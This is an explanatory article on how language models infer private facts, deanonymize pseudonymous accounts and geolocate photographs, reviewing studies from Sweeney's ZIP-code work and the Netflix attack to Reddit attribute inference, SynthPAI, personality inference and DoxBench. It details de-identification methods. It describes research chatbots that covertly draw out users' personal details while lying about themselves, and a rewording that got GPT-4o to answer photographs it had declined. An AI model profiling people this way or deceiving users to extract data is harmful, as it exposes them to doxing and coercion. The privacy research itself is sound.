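# How language models compile dossiers on people and infer private facts from public data

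## What a dossier is, and what protected people before language models

A dossier is a file on one named person, assembled from many sources. Police forces, credit agencies, journalists and private detectives have long compiled them. Much of what goes into one is public, such as property registers, race results in a newspaper, staff pages and years of forum comments. Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is investigators' name for work that relies only on sources anyone can consult or buy access to. Compiling a dossier used to be slow and expensive, which largely determined who became the subject of one.

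Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, change how much work it takes to compile a dossier. A model can read a few hundred posts and estimate where their author lives. An agent, a language model that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, can run searches, open the results, compare them and write up its findings. Most of the research on how well these systems do this dates from 2023 or later, and understanding it requires knowing what was possible before. Researchers had shown by 2008 that a handful of facts can pick out almost anyone in a large dataset, yet most people who wrote online under a false name stayed anonymous.

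### Inference, deanonymization and aggregation

Ruth Calder, an invented example, dispatches school buses in Duluth, Minnesota, and posts about quilting on a forum as "tidewater". Her account is pseudonymous, meaning that it has a lasting name that is not her real name. She has never told the forum where she lives, but she has complained that the lift bridge made her late for work and once mentioned that the ships stop in January. A reader could conclude from these posts that she lives in Duluth and still not know who she is. This is attribute inference, which means working out a fact about a person, such as their city or income, that the text never states.

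Deanonymization links the account to Ruth Calder, or to another account of hers. Suppose a local paper printed photographs of the quilts at the county fair with their makers' names, and one photograph shows the quilt that tidewater posted the week before. A single match like this can be enough to make the link, without any guesses about her city, her job or anything else.

Aggregation means combining facts that are harmless separately but together reveal something new. For example, the county's property records give Ruth Calder's address. A running club lists her in the group that sets out at six on Saturday mornings. An obituary from last spring names her as the surviving spouse. Different people published these facts for good reasons, but anyone who combines them learns that she probably lives alone and that her house is empty early on Saturday mornings.

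A wrong deanonymization does more damage to the file than a wrong inference, because everything the investigator adds afterwards is about the wrong person. A wrong inference adds only one false line.

Reconnaissance is the gathering of information on a target before an attempt to influence, deceive or pressure them. A campaign to pressure someone, such as an official to resign or a witness to stay silent, needs four things from it: the right person, a way to reach them, something they care about or fear, and confidence that this information is true. Finding the right person means deanonymizing an account or, if the campaign starts from a name, telling apart the people who share it. Contact details mostly come from aggregation. What a person cares about may not appear in any record, and then someone has to infer it from what the person writes. Confidence matters because a threat built on a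 wrong fact shows the target that the sender is guessing.

### Recall, precision and abstention

Researchers can measure how much confidence a method deserves. Suppose an investigator has 100 pseudonymous accounts and a candidate pool (the set of people or accounts searched for a match) that contains all 100 owners. The method names an owner for 50 of the accounts and gives no answer for the other 50. Of the 50 names, 45 are right. Precision, the share of the method's guesses that are correct, is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Recall, the share of findable people whom the method correctly identifies, is 45 out of 100, or 45%. Giving no answer when a match is too uncertain is called abstention, and it keeps precision high but lowers recall. If the investigator forces an answer every time, the same method might get 60 right and 40 wrong, and both precision and recall would be 60%.

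*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions and points out that an account's owner may not be in the pool at all. If the example included another 100 accounts whose owners were not in the pool, recall would not change, because nobody could have found those owners there. But every name the method gave for one of those accounts would be wrong, and if it named ten, precision would drop from 90% to 75%. Researchers often build their tests so that the right answer is always in the pool, as Lermen and colleagues do for most of theirs, but an investigator working on a real case can't be sure that it is.

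Whether recall or precision matters more depends on the purpose. Identifying one particular person takes high recall or luck, but an attacker who will accept any victim out of 100,000 can succeed with a recall of a few percent, provided the names found are correct.

### Postcode, birth date and sex

The best-known result on identification doesn't require any writing by the target. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Most states also collected records of hospital stays, and many gave them to researchers or sold them to companies. These records omitted names but often included ZIP code, birth date and sex. Anyone with both lists could match them on those three fields and link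 names to diagnoses. Hayes (2014), in the magazine *American Scientist*, recounts that Sweeney used this method in 1997 to find the hospital records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, and that Weld confirmed them.

Sweeney then estimated how many Americans such a join could expose. Using 1990 census summaries, she concluded that ZIP code, birth date and sex were probably enough to single out 216 million of 248 million people, or 87%. With the town in place of the ZIP code, the share was 53%, and with the county it was 18%. She called this kind of combination a quasi-identifier, meaning that the elements together match one person or very few, although none of them names anyone alone.

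Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, recounted the share of Americans singled out by ZIP code, sex and date of birth and got lower figures, 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle's figure for counties, 14.8%, is close to Sweeney's, so the disagreement is about ZIP codes. Golle could not explain it without more detail about Sweeney's procedure, but suspected the census tables. Nobody could query the full 1990 count by ZIP code, and the smaller sample that allowed such queries grouped ages into five-year bands. Golle's method can be checked, so 63% is the safer figure to use. By Golle's count, ZIP code, sex and year of birth single out only 0.2% of Americans; adding the month raises that to 4.2%, and adding the day raises it to 63.3%.

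The arithmetic behind these percentages is easier to follow in bits, where one bit of information halves the number of people who fit a description. According to a primer by the digital-rights group EFF, a fact that is true of a share *p* of the population carries −log₂ *p* bits, so sex carries 1 bit and a birthday without the year carries 8.51. Singling out one person among 300 million Americans takes about 28 bits. If people were spread evenly over 30,000 ZIP codes, 36,500 birth dates (a hundred years of 365 days) and two sexes, the ZIP code would carry 14.9 bits, the birth date 15.2 and sex 1, for a total of about 31. Bits add up like this only when the facts are independent, so a star sign adds nothing once the birthday is known.

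Thirty-one bits are not quite enough to single out everybody, even though only 28 are needed. They give about seven possible combinations for every person, but chance still puts some people in the same one. Hayes's calculation assumes that the population is spread evenly, with 5,000 people of each sex in each ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 4,999 shares a given person's birth date is then (1 − 1/36,500)^4,999, or 87%. This matches Sweeney's percentage exactly, which is odd because the real population is not evenly spread.

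Uneven spread lowers the share of people who are unique because more people live in crowded places. In the imaginary country, about 50 residents share a ZIP code, sex and year of birth, and most of them have a birthday that none of the others share. Golle gives the example of College Station, Texas, a university town where a 19-year-old woman shares her ZIP code, sex and age with 3,744 others. That is about ten women for each birthday, so practically none of them is unique. In a ZIP code with a few hundred residents, nearly everyone is unique, but that adds only a few hundred people to the national total. Cook calculates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that the three facts provide 29.7 bits, which leaves a much smaller margin over the number needed to identify one person.

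A person with a unique combination of details may also be hard to identify. Hayes cites Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University, who objects that proving a combination belongs to one person requires a register of the entire population, and voter lists leave many people out. A trial on volunteers from the Personal Genome Project, which publishes the DNA data of people who agree to it, supports his point. About 579 participants had also given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that Sweeney's team used voter lists and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames and variant first names as correct. *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's Data Privacy Lab, gives a range of 84 to 97%. Most of the names were therefore right, but the team correctly identified only about 40%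 of the participants at best, well below the 63% that Golle's count would suggest.

### The Netflix attack

A careful publisher can delete or blur ZIP codes and birth dates. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that doing so does not protect people when the remaining data record many of each person's choices. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, had released 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a million-dollar contest to improve its recommendations. The records contained no names, only films, ratings from one to five, and dates. Netflix assured contestants that even a subscriber who knew all of their own ratings probably could not reliably pick them out.

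The attacker starts by knowing some films the target has seen, roughly what the target thought of them and roughly when. These details might come from a chat at work or a public review page, and some may be wrong. The attacker gives each film a weight of 1/log *n*, where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film that 100 people rated counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 people rated. Less-rated films count more because knowing that somebody watched an obscure documentary rules out far more people than knowing that they watched a blockbuster.

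Next the attacker scores every record in the dataset. For each known film in a record, the attacker adds some of that film's weight to the record's score, adding more the closer the record's rating and date are to what the attacker believes. The attacker then subtracts the second-highest score from the highest and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they vary. The method reports the highest-scoring record as a match only if the result is above 1.5.

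This last rule lets the algorithm decline to name a match, and the attack depends on it. Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the target might well be missing, but some record would still score highest. When the target's record is missing, the top candidates score well only by coincidence, and their scores tend to be close together. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by deleting a target's record and running the search again, and with high probability the algorithm correctly returned no match.

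An attacker needed to know very little about a subscriber to find their record. Eight ratings, two of them completely wrong, with dates accurate to within 14 days, were enough to single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Without any dates, an attacker who was right about six of eight films outside the 500 most popular could still single out 84%. Identifying one subscriber among 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information. For the 32% whom two ratings failed to identify, only about 3 bits were missing, which left a shortlist of roughly eight. This worked because most subscribers had no one else in the dataset whose list of films much resembled theirs.

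Those percentages come from simulations in which the researchers drew the scraps of information from the same record they then tried to find. They also ran a much smaller test with outside information, searching the Netflix data for a few dozen users of IMDb, a public film site. For two users, the best match scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up; for nearly all the others, the gap was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are unlikely to be coincidence. One of the records included ratings of political and religious films that the user had not made public, and the researchers could guess at the person's views from them. Narayanan and Shmatikov offered the test as a proof of concept, and it gives no estimate of what share of IMDb users an attacker could find. Lermen and colleagues still used the method as their baseline in 2026.

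### Likes and writing style

Sparse data of this kind can also be used to infer private traits. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, collected the Facebook Likes and profiles of 58,466 American volunteers, along with questionnaire results for some of them. They reduced each person's Likes to at most 100 numbers and used ordinary regressions to predict each trait. Given one random person from each of two groups, the model correctly identified which was which in 95% of pairs for Black and white Americans, 88% for gay and straight men, 85% for Democrats and Republicans, and 60% for people whose parents had separated and people whose parents had stayed together. The 88% does not mean that a man the model marks as gay is 88% likely to be gay. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample had a profile indicating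 that they were gay, so most of the men marked could easily be straight. The predictions relied little on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Income was harder to predict. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, used the Likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans and reached a correlation of 0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in income. Such results describe tendencies across many people and are a weak basis for a claim about one person. Even a wrong guess can do harm, as Kosinski and colleagues note, and in some places a person could be imprisoned or killed over a false suspicion about their sexuality.

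Writing style is another trace that people leave without meaning to. Statisticians used it in the early 1960s to settle who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers. How often a writer chooses "since" over "because" provides less than one bit of information about who they are, but many such habits together make a profile. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, raised the number of authors that such methods could handle from about 300 to 100,000. They removed three posts from a blog, reduced each post to about 1,200 measurements that had little to do with its topic, such as the frequency of capitalised words or the structure of sentences, and searched for the blog it came from. The first guess was right 20% of the time, and the right blog was among the first 20 guesses 35% of the time. Narayanan's account of the work, *Is Writing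 Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), adds that when the method abstained on doubtful cases, precision rose above 80% while recall halved to 10%, which would still be 10,000 bloggers. When the task was to find a different blog by the same person, as a real investigator often must, the first guess was right only about 12% of the time. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, also found that the best methods of the day did worse when the known and unknown texts came from different settings. Writers could apparently defeat the 2012 method by deliberately changing their style, but *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) suggests that this defence has since become less reliable.

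### Practical obscurity

Even so, Lermen and colleagues observe that pseudonymous accounts remained largely untouched. Such attacks needed either structured data, with facts already sorted into matching columns, or long manual work by skilled investigators, who reserved it for valuable targets.

These earlier methods still needed human labour. The Netflix attack compares two tables of films, ratings and dates. Before a similar algorithm could use Ruth Calder's forum posts, somebody would have to read the remark about the bridge, know which city it fits and type the city into a column. Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of volunteers whose traits they already knew before they could predict other people's. Style analysis worked on raw text but usually produced only a shortlist, and Narayanan expected a person to continue from there by checking the topics, locations and times of posts.

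An investigator's time is expensive. If investigating one account takes three hours, ten thousand accounts take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work, and many of those hours would be spent on accounts whose owners the investigator never identifies.

Practical obscurity is the protection people have because finding and joining public facts about them takes work. The Society of American Archivists traces the term to a 1989 US Supreme Court case. A CBS News correspondent had asked the FBI for its compiled criminal record on a private citizen. The correspondent could have got arrest information at local courthouses, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. But the Court let the government withhold the file. According to a Department of Justice summary, the Court described such records as compilations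 of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information". In the Court's view, a person could have a privacy interest in the compiled file even if anyone willing to travel and ask could get the separate entries.

Outside the courtroom, nobody had adopted this protection as a policy, and some people had much more of it than others. Politicians, celebrities and anyone with a determined enemy had little, because somebody was willing to spend hours researching them. Ruth Calder had a great deal, because nobody was going to spend a week investigating a quilting account.

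## Inferring private facts from ordinary posts, 2023–2024

Until 2023, researchers studying privacy and language models mostly looked at what the models had memorised. A model learns from a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and can sometimes repeat a passage word for word. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to print a real person's name, email address and phone number. Mireshghallah (2023) shows the output, with the details masked, in a slide deck on the risks of language models. This kind of leak can only expose details that were in the training data.

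A model can infer facts about people who don't appear in its training data. If Ruth Calder wrote her post about the lift bridge this morning, long after a model's training ended, the model could still work out that she lives in Duluth, because it only needs to know about the bridge. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) therefore asked what a model can work out about the writer of a text it has never seen.

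### The hook turn

*Beyond Memorization* opens with an example of three harmless remarks by an invented person, who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work "waiting for a hook turn", is angry that a shop now charges more for a 34D, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The matching profile is a 47-year-old woman in Melbourne.

The mention of a hook turn points to Melbourne. To make one, a driver crosses the intersection from the outer lane, waits at the far side until the lights change for the cross street, then turns. Central Melbourne has kept this rule for cars so that turning traffic doesn't block the trams. Few other places have it for cars, and the name is Australian. The clue is strong but not conclusive, because cyclists make hook turns all over Australia and in New Zealand, and the author never mentions a car.

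The bra size is good evidence that the author is a woman, although people sometimes shop for someone else. The television series is the weakest of the three clues. *Twin Peaks* first ran in 1990 and 1991, so someone who was 12 to 18 at the time would have been about 44 to 51 in 2023. The age of 47 is roughly the middle of that range, but a younger person could have watched a recording years later.

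Even if all three conclusions are right, they fit more than 200,000 women in a city of about five million. Staab and colleagues point out that an attacker could find a name by combining inferred facts with public records, and cite Sweeney's work on postcode, birth date and sex. But a city and an approximate age are much less specific than the facts Sweeney used, so an attacker would need more clues from the same account to identify the person.

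### The Reddit study

For the main experiment, Staab and colleagues used real comments from Reddit, a discussion site divided into thousands of forums by topic. They started with more than a billion comments from 2012 to early 2016 and kept about 50 million, which about 1.6 million users had posted in 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. These included forums for parents, people with student loans, and particular cities and trades. The researchers drew users at random and ended up with 520 profiles containing 5,814 comments. Most profiles were short, and the longest was about four and a half pages.

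Two of the researchers then spent a week reading the profiles and recording what they could establish about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and again for how hard it had been to find. At difficulty level 1 the commenter states the fact outright, and at level 3 the reader has to do some reasoning. For levels 4 and 5 the labellers could use a search engine, but not a language model. They could also see which forum each comment came from, information the models were not given. They produced 1,184 labels, and the test used the 1,066 for which the labeller was at least "quite certain".

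Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each gave three ranked guesses per attribute. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was the most accurate. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. Larger models generally did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% and the largest got 66%.

| Attribute | Labels in the test | GPT-4's first guess correct (2023) |
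|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The location result is the most impressive, although three attributes have higher percentages. GPT-4 had to name a place without a list of options, whereas sex had two options and relationship status four. The labellers recorded the most exact place they could establish, and a vaguer answer, such as Ohio for Cleveland, did not count as correct. If they could establish only a country, naming the country was enough. GPT-4 did worst on income, but that figure is imprecise because it rests on only 40 labels. Its second guess often corrected the first, and counting both guesses raised its accuracy to 87%. One recurring mistake was ranking "low income" ahead of "no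 income".

The overall figure depends on which facts appeared in the posts. Sex made up over a quarter of the labels and was the easiest attribute to infer. If all eight attributes counted equally, GPT-4 would have scored 81%.

About a quarter of the labels were also at level 1, meaning the author had stated the fact. Finding such a fact is useful for a dossier but isn't inference. Staab and colleagues report that GPT-4's accuracy on five of the attributes (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income) fell less than one might expect at higher levels. GPT-4 got 85% of the stated facts right, 78% at levels 2 and 3, and 84% at level 4. Most level 4 labels were locations that a person would have to look up, perhaps using the name of a local drink. A model trained on much of the web may already have learned about the drink, just as it has learned about hook turns. At level 5 GPT-4 got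 69% right, but that is only nine of thirteen labels.

Because the comments were old and public, the models might have been trained on them. To check, the researchers took 720 of the longer comments, gave the models the beginning of each and asked them to continue it. Across all the models they could test, they found only a few matches, all text that appears widely on the web, such as links to well-known sites, two famous jokes and a paragraph of law. They could not run the test on Anthropic's models, and it detects only recall that is nearly word for word. Still, it makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the results.

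### Four cents a profile

The labellers spent 112 hours on the profiles, and GPT-4 processed them in 27.5 minutes, about 240 times faster. At $20 an hour, the human work would have cost about $2,250, compared with about $20 for GPT-4.

The time comparison somewhat overstates the model's speed. Staab and colleagues ran eight copies of GPT-4 at once, so a single copy needed about 25 seconds per profile against 13 minutes for a person, which is about 30 times faster. But anyone can run eight copies, or eight hundred if the provider allows it, which is much easier than hiring eight hundred investigators. Cost matters more than speed for practical obscurity. At just under four cents a profile, ten thousand accounts would have cost less than 400 dollars in 2023, so an investigator could include Ruth Calder's account without having a reason to pick it out. The investigator would get a list of probable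 cities, ages and jobs, but no names.

### How far to trust the 85%

The labels record what two careful readers concluded about the 520 Reddit users, and nobody checked them with the users themselves. A model that makes the same mistake as the readers is therefore scored as correct. To test the labels, the researchers labelled about a quarter of the dataset twice. The two labellers agreed on 222 of 246 facts, or 90%, and only seven of the disagreements were serious. On the 222 facts, GPT-4's first guess matched the agreed label 92.7% of the time. This suggests that some of its apparent errors were probably due to doubtful labels, although facts on which two people agree are also likely to be easier to infer.

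A second test used labels made by other people. PAN, a yearly competition in text forensics, had published sets of 100 tweets per author, with equal numbers of men and women. GPT-4 identified the author's sex correctly in 1,715 of 1,900 cases, or 90%, while always answering "male" would have scored 50%. The best entry in the 2018 competition had reached 82% after training on such data, though it was tested on a different sample.

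The choice of profiles is a bigger problem. Staab and colleagues picked forums where people talk about themselves and instructed labellers to collect profiles that contained personal facts. Even so, the labels cover only 1,184 of 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 people), or 28%. GPT-4's first guess was correct for about 910 of the labels, fewer than two per person. The study scored the model only where a human had found something to infer, so it doesn't show how often a model would confidently supply an income for somebody whose posts contain no clue to it. A dossier with eight lines to fill in would invite many such guesses.

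A model can also guess well without a direct clue, by knowing what is typical. The researchers showed this with census records of 1,000 foreign-born residents of New York. They gave GPT-4 a few facts about a person, such as area, occupation and marital status, and asked for another, such as income. For all five attributes tested, GPT-4 did better than always giving the most common answer. For place of birth, income and sex, it nearly matched a program trained on about 100,000 such records. These guesses are right on average but wrong about unusual people, such as a school bus dispatcher who has inherited a fortune but would still be listed with a dispatcher's income.

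### A chatbot that draws people out

Besides analyzing existing text, Staab and colleagues built a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and place of residence. They considered it unethical to test the chatbot on real people, so another copy of GPT-4 played the user, with an invented biography and instructions not to reveal these facts.

One of the invented users was a 31-year-old programmer in Zurich, who opened by mentioning a programming forum. The chatbot asked whether people wrote code differently where the user lived, and the user mentioned alpine peaks in reply. The chatbot then claimed to live in Canada and asked about cold weather, and the user described clearing a foot of snow from the driveway. When asked about winter festivities, the user mentioned fondue and mulled wine at the Christmas markets. By then, without having asked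 where the user lived, the chatbot had written in its private notes that the user was almost certainly in a mountainous part of Europe.

Over 224 such conversations with 20 invented users, the chatbot's first guess was right 59% of the time: 60% for location, 50% for age and 68% for sex. The result for sex is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The experiment also doesn't show how real people would behave, since a model told to act out a biography may give more or fewer hints than a person would.

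Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, later tested a related idea on 502 real people, each of whom talked to one of twelve chatbots and learned the study's full purpose afterwards. The trial measured what people disclosed, not what a model could infer. More than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot designed to collect personal details gave it some, compared with 24% of people who saw an ordinary form asking for them. The chatbots that asked most openly collected the most information but also got more lies. The researchers could confirm false answers from 40 participants. Of these, 33 had talked to chatbots that either asked directly or offered help and then asked, and only four had talked to the version that responded with sympathy and stories about other people. That version collected less than the openly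 inquisitive ones, but participants trusted it about as much as an ordinary chatbot. It may therefore be more useful for reconnaissance, where a false fact can ruin the attempt.

### SynthPAI, a dataset of people who don't exist

The Reddit study was hard for others to repeat. The researchers kept the profiles private, because publishing them would have exposed the people studied, and released 525 synthetic examples instead. These were answers to single questions and didn't read much like forum discussions. Existing public datasets usually covered only age and sex.

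To fill the gap, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues populated an imitation of Reddit with 300 invented people (*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, 2024). GPT-4 described each person's writing style and wrote them a biography covering the same eight attributes. Language models then played these people in 103 discussion threads, with instructions to hint at the biography without stating its facts. A human reviewed all 7,823 comments in the resulting dataset, SynthPAI, and labelled what a reader could infer from them. In a test that used equal numbers of comments from SynthPAI and the real Reddit, 40 participants identified the source correctly only 51.9% of the time.

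GPT-4 again did best among 18 models, with 76% accuracy, and Claude 3 Opus was close behind. GPT-4's accuracy was 93% for sex, 80% for location, 69% for age and 67% for income. Scores were about ten points lower than on the real comments, but the models ranked in roughly the same order. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute much of the difference to real people sometimes stating their age or home town outright.

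SynthPAI has a clear advantage over the Reddit data because the biographies contain the true answers. It also allows a check on base rates. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a study of what a model's internal state reveals about the text it has processed, reports that always guessing the median age comes within five years for only 24% of the invented authors. GPT-4's 69% is far higher, but it covers only the authors whose age a reader could infer.

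However, the SynthPAI dataset has its own biases. The researchers kept a label only if the human reader's conclusion matched the biography, which left 1,110 of a possible 2,400 facts. This removes cases where everything in the text points to the wrong answer. The instruction to make comments strongly reflect the biography may also produce people who are more typical than real ones. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), which describes a system for profiling whole accounts, reports that SynthPAI's users post less often than real Reddit users and write much shorter posts. SynthPAI is better suited to comparing models or defences than to estimating how exposed a real person is.

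### Personality

An attacker might learn what would frighten or flatter someone from their personality, but not from knowing that they are a married teacher in Leeds. Several researchers in this period tested whether models could infer personality. They mostly used the Big Five, a standard set of traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) that psychologists measure with questionnaires.

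*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) compared models' estimates from social media posts with the users' own questionnaire scores. The average correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. GPT-4's estimates account for about a tenth of the variation between people. If the scores follow bell curves, GPT-4's estimates would correctly identify which of two people scores higher on a trait such as extraversion about 60% of the time. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes this accuracy as similar to that of older methods and notes that it differed between demographic groups. The model was more convenient than older methods because it needed no training on thousands of people with known scores.

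Conversation gives better results if the chatbot asks the right questions. Peters (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had people talk to versions of a GPT-4 chatbot. The correlation averaged 0.44 when the chatbot tried to draw out relevant information, 0.22 when it put more weight on natural conversation, and 0.12 when it behaved as an ordinary assistant. People found the probing version just as pleasant and natural as the conversational one. A correlation of 0.44 would put two people in the right order only about 65% of the time. An attacker who used these inferences to choose between threats and flattery would often choose wrongly, and would probably learn more from a single post about what worries the target.

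### What newer models score

The Reddit test left little room to improve on GPT-4's score. Its two labellers agreed on only 90% of facts, so even a model that inferred every fact correctly would disagree with some of the labels. Today's models, several generations newer, could therefore be considerably better at the task and score only a little higher.

Accuracy on SynthPAI has more room to improve, but researchers have often kept testing older models on it. *GraphProfiler* (September 2026) runs every method it compares on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It also adds 208 real Reddit users whose age and sex come from tags they chose themselves rather than from a labeller's guess. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report about 50% accuracy for open-source models before they apply their method of rewriting posts.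 That is well below GPT-4's score in 2024, so an attacker's choice of model can matter more than how recent the model is.

Related tests suggest that newer models still have trouble with some attributes. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what GPT-5.2 Thinking inferred about users from their conversations with it. Two thirds of its inferences about where they lived received high scores, but only 45% of those about their families did. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), four models read 50 tweets per person, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek did noticeably worse at inferring occupation when they had to choose among finer job categories.

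Inferring a person's age from a short text remains difficult. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026 on three answers, one of them by a 17-year-old. The study reports that the models misjudged the writers' ages and that their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. It covers only one teenager's writing, so it can't give a general error rate, but it used much stronger models than GPT-4.

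## Photographs, account histories and named people, late 2024–2025

From late 2024, researchers went beyond inferring a few facts from a person's posts. They tested whether models could work out where someone took a photograph, and built agents that read an account's whole history or looked up real people by name and wrote profiles of them.

### Locating a photograph

Suppose Ruth Calder posts a picture of a quilt drying on her porch. Behind it, cars drive on the right and a yellow line runs down the middle of the road, which suggests North America. Birch and spruce trees rule out most of the south. A steep street that ends at a large body of water narrows the location to a handful of towns on the Great Lakes, and a legible street sign could show which one.

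Locating a scene gets harder as the answer gets more specific. In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) had six models explore scenes in Street View, Google's street-level photography. The models named the right country 52 to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but the right city only 14 to 50% of the time. Plants, climate and the side of the road people drive on are enough to identify a country, but identifying the city takes local knowledge, such as the names of businesses or the look of the street furniture.

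Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are well suited to combining such clues. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could also enlarge parts of a picture and search the web. Two weeks later, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave it a photograph of an unremarkable beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in California, citing the colour of the sand, the surf and the grey winter sky. Sceptics suspected that the file contained hidden coordinates, or that o3 had used earlier conversations that revealed where Piper lived. The second suspicion was reasonable. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) reports having to switch off ChatGPT's memory to stop o3 from using past chats.

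In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the writer Scott Alexander tested o3 on old personal photographs that had never been online, using screenshots flipped left to right to guard against hidden data. From a picture of rocks and a home-made flag, o3 correctly placed the scene just north-east of Gorak Shep, a settlement in Nepal. It wrongly placed a Californian dormitory room in Ohio, a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest and a stretch of the Mekong on the Ganges. It also failed to locate Alexander's former house in Michigan, the picture most like one an investigator would want to locate. o3 guessed a suburb of Minneapolis and estimated about a 40% chance that this was within 15 km.

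One reader who ran more tests concluded that o3 did best on places that tourists often photograph. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, Alexander agrees that this fits the results, since the beach and the Nepalese trail are popular with tourists and the house is not. Most homes aren't tourist sights either, so the early successes probably made o3 look more useful for finding homes than it was.

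Two other tests that spring involved simple ways to mislead o3. Willison (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, describes a match at GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of Street View scenes. o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson over five rounds, although its guess was closer in only two of them. Patterson also put false coordinates in the image files, but o3 flagged them as inconsistent with the scenery. Blurring was more effective in TechRadar's *You can't hide from ChatGPT*. When the background of the reporter's selfie was blurred, o3 narrowed the location only to midtown Manhattan, and it did better with the unblurred version.

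### DoxBench

These tests involved only a few pictures each. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger one in *Doxing via the Lens*, with 500 photographs they took on iPhones in six parts of California. The set, called DoxBench, imitates what people post, and the researchers staged more than 100 of the scenes, including selfies. They asked 13 models for the address in each picture and compared the answers with those of 268 people who had little or no experience of the task. An answer counted as correct if it was within 564 metres of the right place, the distance California's privacy law uses to define a precise location.

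| | Photographs answered | Median error when answered | Hits, as a share of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

The best models were therefore about three times as likely as an inexperienced person to score a hit. But a hit doesn't usually identify a house. A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre, which in a Californian suburb can contain a thousand homes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within that distance for one photograph in five. A typical error of four or five kilometres still leaves a large part of a city to search.

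GPT-4o's median error looks far better than GPT-5's only because GPT-4o answered one photograph in eight. Nearly half of its answers were hits, so its precision was high, but it answered so few that its recall was low. It could also score hits on some of the photographs it declined. When Luo and colleagues changed the instructions, GPT-4o answered 74% of the photographs it had declined before and scored hits on 11.6% of them. Neither an attacker nor the person in the photograph can rely on a model's reluctance to answer.

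Photographs of homes were harder for the models to locate than photographs of people in public places. Across the models, the hit rate was about 11 percentage points lower for a home with nobody in the picture, and nearly 3 points lower again for a person at home. The hardest pictures showed the scene only as a reflection, for instance in a car body, and the models scored hits on only 3.5% of them. Luo and colleagues included these pictures because a stalker in Japan had found a singer's address from a reflection in her eyes.

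The researchers examined 596 answers in which a model had named the right metropolitan area for a picture taken at a home, to see which clues mattered. Regional building styles, plants and lighting were among the most common. The models also used street signs, licence plates and rubbish bins. Removing every clue before posting is hard, because a home's architecture is difficult to hide.

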